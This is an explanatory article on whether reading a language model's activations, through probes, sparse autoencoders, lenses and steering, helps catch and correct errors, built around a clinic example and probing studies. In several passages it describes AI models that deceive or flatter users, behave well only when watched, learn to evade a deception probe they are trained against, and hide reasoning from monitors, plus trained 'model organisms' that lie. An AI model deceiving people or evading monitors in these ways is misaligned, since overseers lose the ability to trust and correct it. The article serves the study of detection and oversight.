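# Does reading a model's internal knowledge make it safer to deploy? Interpretability as a route to error correction

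## What it means to read a model's internal knowledge

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Much of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Researchers have repeatedly found that they can recover the right answer to a question from a model's internal numbers even when the model writes a wrong one. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the knowledge-action gap. The gap matters for safety because someone might use what is visible inside a model to catch or repair an error before it harms anyone.

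Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients, and a woman eight months pregnant writes that she has a severe headache and blurred vision. She needs urgent care, because both can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model's draft suggests rest and plenty of water, but a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers marks her message as an emergency. Basu and colleagues studied this kind of failure in 400 short patient cases. Their classifier distinguished emergencies from harmless cases almost perfectly, but when they tried to correct the model's replies by changing its internals, they fixed only a minority of the missed emergencies.

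### From text to activations

Developers choose a language model's architecture and training text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, compares this process to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain.

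When the patient's message arrives, the model cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a result and adds it on, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps, a vector h changes at each layer as follows:

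h_next = h + attention(h) + feedforward(h + attention(h))

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. At any point it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Information stays in it unless a later layer removes it, which is one reason a fact can be present in the stream without ever affecting the output.

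A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it processes text. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents them as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a 20-token message produces 680 vectors, or about 1.7 million numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats.

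A vector of 2,560 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. Most of the methods below assume that a property such as truth or danger corresponds to a direction in that space, and that an activation further along that direction has more of the property. This assumption often holds well enough to be useful, but it may not hold for a given property.

### Tools for reading activations

A linear probe is the simplest tool. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2016. To build one for emergencies, researchers collect messages that doctors have labelled, run them through the model without changing its weights, and save the activations at some layer. They then fit a list of weights w, as long as the activation h, and a constant b, so that

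score = w·h + b

comes out high for emergencies and low for everything else. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A further function usually squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A message has many tokens, so the probe needs some way to combine them; Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a basic version that averages the score over all of them. Probes cost very little to run, since the model computes the activations anyway.

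Information is decodable if a probe can recover it. Writers often call such information the model's internal knowledge, though researchers dispute whether decodability is enough to make it knowledge. A probe trained on two labelled groups of messages finds whatever separates them, and the model itself may not use it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, warns, "Decodability is not causality."

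Probes need labels, so they find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It starts from the observation that models seem to store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, by letting the directions overlap slightly. The autoencoder is a separate small network with two halves. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of features, a, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Training minimises

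‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|aᵢ|

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once. Zhang and colleagues give a typical list length of 16 to 128 times that of the original vector, which for Gemma-3-4B would mean roughly 41,000 to 328,000 features. People, or other AI models, then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers began applying the method to language models in earnest in 2023, and Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one commercial model, among them one for "genres of music that express discontent". The reconstruction is never exact, so some of what the activation held goes missing.

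The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, translates a vector from an earlier layer into words. It applies the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into word probabilities, showing which word the model would rank highest if it stopped there. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), this works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, whose vectors are not yet in the same coordinates as the last layer's. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, tries to correct for this by measuring how a small change at each layer affects what the model goes on to write, averaged over many texts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example similar to the clinic's. A user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without realising the danger, and the J-lens showed the words "WARNING" and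 "dangerous" while Claude was still processing the message.

The most recent tools describe a model's activations in whole sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes false, and some mention details that were never in the text the model was processing.

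### Tools for changing activations

To find out whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes. Activation patching, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) traces to two papers from 2020, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a prompt asking for the capital of Russia and replaced the activation at the word "Russia" with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Japan. The answer became Tokyo when they made the swap at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 on it stayed Moscow, because the model had already passed the information about the country to later tokens.

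The same researchers found a case where a reading alone would mislead. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The J-lens shows "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Across a set of such questions, swapping the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92 to 98% of cases, but the model did not use the copy at the end. Anthropic compares a reading like the one at the end to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

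Steering changes activations in order to change behaviour. In its usual form it adds a multiple of a direction v while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations for two groups of texts and subtracting one average from the other. For the clinic, v could be the average for emergencies minus the average for harmless messages, which points towards "this is an emergency". Basu and colleagues instead used the average for emergencies the model had caught minus the average for those it had missed, which points towards whatever accompanies a correct reply. v can also come from an SAE feature. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A strong push in any direction may alter a reply, so careful researchers also test a random vector of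 the same size.

### Detection and correction

The eight invented messages in the table show how researchers measure a probe. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the model's own draft.

| Message | Emergency? | Probe score | Model's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing chest pain | Yes | 0.95 | Urgent care |
| Eight months pregnant, severe headache, blurred vision | Yes | 0.80 | Rest and water |
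| Face swelling after a new antibiotic | Yes | 0.60 | Urgent care |
| Feverish baby who is hard to wake | Yes | 0.35 | Wait until morning |
| Sore jaw after dental work | No | 0.70 | Routine advice |
| Mild headache after a bad night | No | 0.40 | Routine advice |
| Request for more allergy tablets | No | 0.15 | Routine advice |
| Question about opening hours | No | 0.05 | Routine advice |

Suppose the clinic flags every message that scores above 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies flagged, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages flagged by mistake, here one of four, or 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 flags the message about the baby, which raises sensitivity to 100%, but it also flags the message about the mild headache, which raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

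AUROC describes the probe without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency scores above a randomly chosen harmless message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 16 pairs of an emergency and a harmless message, and the emergency scores higher in 13 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The model's own drafts recommend urgent care for two of the four emergencies, a sensitivity of 50%. Comparing the probe's sensitivity with the model's at the same false-positive rate is a fairer way to measure the knowledge-action gap than subtracting the model's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC, because AUROC and sensitivity measure different things.

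A flag's usefulness also depends on how rare emergencies are. If 20 messages in 1,000 are emergencies, a probe with 75% sensitivity and a 25% false-positive rate catches 15 of them and raises 245 false alarms, so only about one flag in 17 marks a real emergency.

All of this concerns detection, whereas correction means turning a wrong output into a right one. For the pregnant patient, the probe succeeds, at 0.80, but the draft in front of her still recommends rest and water. The probe detects an emergency rather than the model's error, and someone must compare the probe's result with the draft to find the error.

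An edit meant to correct errors can also cause disruptions, where a reply that was right becomes wrong. For example, an edit that makes the model send the pregnant patient to hospital might also make its correct advice about chest pain too mild. If an edit corrects one of the two missed emergencies in the table but disrupts one of the two correct replies, the model gets no more replies right than before. A full count would also include any harmless messages that now get urgent advice.

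### Five routes from a reading to a safer deployment

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) separates insights about a model from the decisions people make because of them. On that view, a reading doesn't make a model safer until someone acts on it. The five main ways to act are to edit the activations, flag the case, retrain the model, hold back its release, or give users an explanation.

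With editing, the clinic's software adds αv to the activations as the model drafts its reply. If this works, the draft tells the patient to go to hospital, and she gets the right advice within seconds without staff having to step in. But editing depends on cause and effect inside the model in a way the other routes do not. The direction has to influence the reply, the edit has to come at a layer and token where it can still affect the reply, and replies that were already right have to stay right.

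Flagging is less demanding because the probe only has to be accurate, whether or not the model uses the information the probe has found. When the score is 0.80, the software withholds the draft and passes the message to a nurse, who writes the correct reply. Google DeepMind already uses probes this way in Gemini, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues also tested a system in which the probe decides the clear cases and a second language model judges the doubtful ones. Flagging doesn't stop the original model from making the same mistakes, and the clinic needs enough nurses to handle the false alarms.

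Retraining tries to correct the fault in the model itself. The developer gathers messages where the probe and the draft disagree, asks doctors to write the right replies, and trains the model further on them. This is too late for the patient who wrote in, but it could help everyone who writes afterwards. The developer then has to test the model again, since training can change other behaviour too, and the old probe may no longer fit the new activations. A reading can also help to find where a fault came from. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible.

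A developer can also run the model on test messages before any patient writes in. If some emergencies show up in the model's activations but not in its replies, the developer can delay the release or limit the model to booking appointments. Amodei hopes developers will be able to use this kind of "brain scan" before deployment as doctors use an MRI, to scan, treat, and scan again. In the clinic's case, though, an ordinary test using messages labeled by doctors would find the same missed emergencies without a scan. A scan is more useful when nobody has the right answers to test against, or when a model behaves differently during testing.

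The last option is to show the reader the advice to rest with a note that the model's activations point to an emergency in pregnancy, and let the reader decide which to trust. Orgad and colleagues say that end users need such a rationale in ordinary human terms, so a list of active features would not be enough. Unlike a flag that stops the draft, a note lets it through, so it helps only if the reader notices it, understands it and trusts it over the reply. A nurse might well do so, but a patient who has never heard of pre-eclampsia might still follow the advice to rest.

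## The argument that reading a model makes it safer, premise by premise

Few people who expect interpretability to make AI safer write out the whole argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, observes that many studies take it for granted that understanding a model's mechanisms leads to safer systems, and calls this assumption "largely untested". In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

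1. Dangerous errors leave a trace in the model's activations.
2. People or their tools can read that trace reliably.
3. The reading stays accurate on inputs that nobody has tested.
4. The reading points to an action that removes the error.
5. The action does no greater harm than the error would have done.

If all five premises hold, a developer who reads a model and acts on the reading can deploy it more safely than one who doesn't. If each step only partly succeeds, the losses multiply. Suppose 90% of dangerous errors leave a trace, a probe finds 90% of those traces in the laboratory, 90% of its successes carry over to real use, and the action fixes 90% of the errors the probe still detects. The developer then removes about 66% of the dangerous errors, before counting any harm the action does.

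### What each route needs

A clinic that reads its model's activations can edit them, flag the case, retrain the model, hold back its release or explain the reading to the user. All of these require a readable trace in the activations, but their other requirements differ.

| Route | How good the reading must be | What has to happen next | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the activations | Accurate on each live message | The edit must change the reply in the right way | Right replies turn wrong |
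| Flag the case | Accurate on each live message | Someone must answer better than the model did | False alarms and delays |
| Retrain the model | Good enough to find examples, which doctors can check | Training must remove the fault on new messages too | New faults elsewhere |
| Hold back release | To stop a release, right about one serious fault; to approve one, able to rule such faults out | The developer must be willing to wait | Lost benefits, or false reassurance |
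| Explain the reading | Accurate on each live message | The user must understand the explanation and act on it | Misplaced trust |

Flagging requires much less than editing because a nurse can answer a flagged message even if the pattern the probe detected has no effect on the model's reply.

Retraining requires the least accuracy from the probe, because doctors can check every example before it enters the training data. The probe can even miss half the errors if the ones it finds resemble the rest. The difficult part is the training, because its effect has to generalize to messages that nobody collected.

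One confirmed fault is enough to justify delaying a model's release. A developer who releases the model because a scan found no faults has to believe that the scan would have found any serious fault, which is far harder to show than the presence of one fault.

### The case for reading models

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to nobody understanding how the models work. Developers worry that a model might learn to deceive people or seek power, but they can't find out by asking it, which he compares to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also discover a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards against misuse) only when someone finds one that works. Some uses, such as mortgage assessments, legally require an explanation that developers of opaque models can't give.

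He proposes a "brain scan" that he hopes will have a high probability of finding deception, power-seeking, openings for jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Between scans, developers would try to correct these problems with their usual training methods. His case therefore relies mainly on retraining and release decisions, and doesn't require anyone to be able to correct a reply by editing activations.

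Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet strongly that a full "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from trying to fully understand models towards nearer-term safety work.

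Orgad and colleagues would also like developers to edit flawed models by finding the components responsible for a fault and changing only those, because retraining is expensive and may cause new problems. They call such "surgical" fixes "not yet fully practical". They argue that without interpretability, developers can't fully establish alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals they intended, because tests show only what the model does, not what it is optimising for.

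### Dangerous errors leave a trace

The best argument for this premise comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a proposed plan. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

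The predictor has to account for tampering with the camera to predict the footage that follows. If it treated the camera as still working, it would predict an empty pedestal when the screen will show a diamond. So the fact that someone tampered with the camera must be somewhere in its computation, even though it never appears on screen. Christiano and colleagues call such facts latent knowledge and ask how to train a model to report them.

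The argument covers only errors that a model makes despite having the relevant information. If a clinic's model never learned that headache and blurred vision are dangerous in late pregnancy, its activations can't contain the right answer, though they might show uncertainty.

Deception may also leave no trace before it happens. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger on a model that would seize power if it could but has never had the chance. Such a model need not be planning anything, just as a factory-cleaning robot need not be planning what to do in a jungle. It may behave well when someone is watching simply because that generally works. Segerie adds that some behaviour depends on things outside the network. If a model follows whatever a recipe book says, for instance, nobody could work out what it will cook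 from its weights alone.

But when the opportunity comes, the model has to compute what to do, and that computation passes through its activations, so a monitor running at that moment might detect it. The objection is therefore stronger against scanning a model before release than against monitoring it in use.

### People can read the trace reliably

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped found mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. He once thought interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he argued that it would probably never be reliable enough for that, though he stressed that he was not very confident about future research. The tools miss things, partly because sparse autoencoders are inexact. Researchers can also misread what they find, and they have no independent record of the model's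 computation to check against. Models seem to contain some clean structure, but also a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

Amodei's own figures support part of this. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the roughly 30 million features Anthropic found in a larger model were at most about 3% of the total. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains his team's move to narrower, practical problems.

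Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. They argue that if such a short explanation captured everything the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model.

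Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. Researchers can record every activation and repeat a run exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. This allows better experiments, but the resulting explanation may still be too long for anyone to use.

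How much this matters depends on what someone wants to read in the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining models neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. The probes and steering directions a clinic might use belong to the same family of methods. A probe for emergencies captures one distinction, and it can work even if the rest of the model isn't understood. The brain scan Amodei hopes for should find many kinds of problems, so it requires understanding much more of the model.

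Another problem with broad scans is that a readable feature may not show whether a model is dangerous. Segerie gives the example of a feature that responds to guns, which could belong to a model that would help someone shoot people or to one that recognises weapons to warn about them. He thinks dangerous properties such as hacking ability or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) belong to the system as a whole, so even a complete list of features would not establish whether the model is dangerous.

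### The reading holds on inputs nobody tested

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that interpretability is most valuable for situations nobody can stage, because someone who sees how a model works can in principle deduce what it would do in them. He compares this to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a weak part that will fail next month. A watchmaker can do this because a watch has few parts and each has a known function. Hendrycks and Hiscott deny that large models are like that. They add that any explanation short enough to use leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

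The vault shows how a reading can pass every available test and still fail. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Let z stand for the predictor's internal state and v for the footage it predicts. Two different reporters could result:

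direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v)

The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into words. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the footage and the plan. People are right on every training case, so T(z) and H(v) give the same answers and fit the labels equally well. If people had mislabeled a few cases, the human simulator would fit better because it would copy their mistakes. When a plan fools the camera completely, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

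Better training data helps only up to a point. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the case correctly. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software weaknesses and the observers overlook it, a reporter that imitates them gets the label wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gets every label right and still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. Their examples show that these failures are possible, but not how often they would happen in practice.

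A clinic's probe has a mild form of the same problem. Because it is trained on doctors' labels, it might learn to recognise messages that a doctor would call urgent, which are not quite the same as messages that are urgent. The difference hardly matters for pre-eclampsia, which doctors know well, but it would matter for a danger that the model had learned from its training text and doctors had not yet recognised.

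In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted on a forum, Christiano argues that a solution would go "much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI", even if it covered only cases where there is little doubt about what the model knows. Natural language autoencoders are a recent attempt at something similar without human labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, although the descriptions became more informative during training.

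Proving that something is absent is harder still. Nanda expects interpretability to be better at revealing a misaligned model than at clearing a safe one, because researchers who find no deception may have missed it. How much a clean scan should reassure a developer depends on how often the scan catches deceptive models. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that a model is deceptive at 10%, and the scan wrongly flags 10% of honest models. If it catches 80% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 9%. To measure how often the scan catches deceptive models, the developer needs models that are known to be deceptive, and researchers mostly have to build those themselves.

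If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they might get around this by running only the part they understood and discarding the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. But explanations of activations are approximate, and the numbers in them may carry information that their labels leave out. Parts that look harmless separately may also do harm together. Orgad and colleagues consider the problem of verifying that dangerous mechanisms are absent "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

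### The reading leads to a fix

Basu and colleagues separate representational interpretability (knowing what a model represents) from operational actionability (being able to use that knowledge to correct errors). They think technical and regulatory writing should distinguish between them, because many plans for human oversight assume that whoever sees an error inside a model can also correct it.

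Segerie makes the point by asking whether reading the mind of a psychopath like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, would make anyone feel safe. Segerie would want Voldemort locked up first, and would rather not deal with him at all. He adds that atomic bombs are still dangerous even though physicists understand them thoroughly. This is a strong objection to the idea that understanding is enough for safety. But someone who could read Voldemort's mind would know when to lock him up, and a nurse who receives a flag is in much the same position.

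Explanations shown to users face a different difficulty. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the cause of an output is not a justification for it, as Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*. When we ask people why they gave an answer, we don't want to hear which of their neurons fired. Likewise, a note that a certain direction was active when the model read the patient's message describes a cause, but the nurse needs the medical reason, which here is the risk of pre-eclampsia. The objection hardly applies to editing and retraining, where developers are looking for causes.

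### The action does no greater harm

Segerie fears that interpretability gives researchers a false sense of control. He describes spending hours studying the mechanisms of a small model and feeling that he understood far more than he did. He also suspects that some safety research mainly makes the development of more powerful AI look legitimate. If a developer releases a model because a scan found no problems, and would otherwise have kept it in testing, the scan may have made the public less safe.

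Segerie cites the warning that training a model against what an interpretability tool detects also trains it to evade the tool. A developer who penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception might teach it to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. Retraining on replies that doctors have corrected is safer in this respect, because it doesn't reward the model for changing the probe's score.

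Insights from interpretability can also make models more powerful. Segerie and Potts both say that better model designs came from the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Potts counts this as proof that the field produces useful results, while Segerie counts it as evidence that the field may speed up the dangers it is supposed to reduce. Their dispute is therefore about whether faster progress in AI is good.

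### Simpler ways to the same end

Even if all five premises hold, a developer might get the same result more easily by other means. Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or trustworthiness, and should look for the best way to achieve those goals. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan doesn't call for abandoning the concept. A clinic that wants every emergency answered, for example, could have a nurse read every message, or forward to staff any message from a pregnant patient with a headache.

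Segerie goes further, writing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it." In 2023 he expected that if a developer found deception in a model, it would be through ordinary prompting. He also thought an AI would have to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, and that reading this text would be easier than probing activations.

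Potts defends interpretability against most of its critics, but he finds this criticism the hardest to answer. He concedes that gains in safety so far have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its replies, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). As far as Potts could tell in August 2025, interpretability played no part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

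Nanda, who works in interpretability, reaches a similar view. He thinks people who dismiss behavioural tests because a deceptive model could fake its outputs often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. He would still use low-compute probes as a first check and examine the doubtful cases with more intensive methods. Even an imperfect probe helps if it catches errors that the other checks miss.

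The alternatives to interpretability have changed since Segerie wrote. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading the text will catch less, and reading activations will become more valuable even if the tools don't improve.

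### Two imagined models

Two hypothetical clinics each receive 100 emergency messages a month, and each clinic's model misses 20 of them. The first clinic's model is transparent, so staff can see every miss as it happens, but editing and retraining have no effect, the replies go out automatically, and nobody can withdraw the model. The second clinic's model is opaque, so nobody can read anything from its activations, but one round of retraining removes any kind of error that doctors have identified.

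Over a year the transparent model misses 240 emergencies, as many as it would if nobody could read it. Suppose the other clinic discovers 15 of the first month's 20 misses because those patients return or complain, while the other five are of a kind that is never discovered. After retraining, the opaque model misses five a month, which brings its total for the year to 75, including the first month's 20. So a model can become much safer without anyone reading it, and even perfect readings don't make a model safer when nobody can act on them.

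Suppose the first clinic can now hold back a reply and pass the message to a nurse. If the nurse answers correctly, the clinic misses no emergencies, even though the model is no better. The nurse also catches the kind of error that nobody discovers in the second clinic. Reading a model helps most with errors that behavioural tests and complaints don't reveal, provided someone can stop the reply.

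## Probing studies: what can be decoded and when it counts as knowledge

A probing study trains a probe on some labelled texts and checks how well it predicts the labels of the rest. These studies supply most of the evidence that a model's errors can be detected from its internal states, and the better ones also test whether the probe still works on unfamiliar inputs. Probing studies rarely establish whether the model knows what the probe has decoded.

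### The first truth probes

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for truth in activations without using labels. They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no", and searched for a probe that gave the two versions probabilities that added up to 1 and were not both near 0.5. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled lists of simple true and false statements to argue that models represent truth along a direction in their activations. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed, however, that probes trained on statements without negation could fail on statements containing "not".

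Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that both sides were partly right. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its own answer to a science question because a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one. A probe trained on every kind of falsehood at once did well on all of them.

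So a single direction can cover many kinds of falsehood, but researchers may find it only if their training data includes each kind, and a developer can't collect examples of a kind of lie nobody has thought of. Further training of the model can also make a probe less accurate. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.62 after Meta trained the model to chat.

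### Answers a model recognises but does not write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer the most careful definition of hidden knowledge. They take a question, collect correct and wrong answers to it, and form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. Knowledge of the fact is then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of writing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use activations, and here it came from a linear probe. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal K is clearly higher than its best external K.

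The researchers asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions of four types: whom someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, and which label released a record. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it never came up. The probe's K was higher than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The gap averaged 40% of the external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

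One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Its output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking it to verify each answer raised this to five, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The probe can't be succeeding by recognising the topic, because it compares answers to the same question. Nor can it have learned the tested facts from its labels, because the researchers kept those facts out of the probe's training data. But the experiment measures something closer to recognition than to recall, as when a student can't remember a name but picks it out of a list. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts.

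That limits how many errors the probe can correct. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, but someone using the model to find an answer wouldn't have the correct one to add.

### Recognising that a tool is needed

A model that can call a calculator or a search engine has to decide when to use it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared that decision with each model's ability. Four small open models answered 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each without tools. If a model got a question wrong at least once, the researchers counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered each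 model the tool and recorded whether the model used it.

The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B made needless calculator calls on 38% of all arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to make needed calls on 39%.

The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. They traced individual questions through two of the models and found that in most mismatches, the first probe was right about whether the tool was needed and the model did the opposite. In many of these cases the probe was confident. The weights of the two probes were also almost perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, where the model chooses its next word. This is weaker evidence than it seems,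 because Ying and colleagues found that the plain angle between two truth probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, compared with 98% for a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot.

Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but the "knowing" may be fairly shallow. Long sums are harder than short ones, so a probe could predict need from the expression's length. The need probe was indeed weaker on factual questions, where the wording reveals little about their difficulty.

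The researchers' software could still act on the information that the model had not used. When it used the probe's output to force or block the token that starts a tool call, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B on new arithmetic problems and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. This worked because the decision has only two options and one token controls it. Correcting bad medical advice would require changing more than one token.

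### Probes for lies

In most of this research, a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on a model instructed either to be honest or to deceive, and reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. They found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the method called for the average score over each reply. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%.

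They then tried the probe on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault. One assumes that every user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives median results for four detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
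|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no to 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model as judge | The reply and the written reasoning | Not compared here | 0.82 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to score lies above honest replies, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary instructions no longer separated the two, so a developer using that threshold would have done little better than guessing. Training may not be the only cause, because this probe also did badly when the researchers merely instructed a model to keep the same secret about gender.

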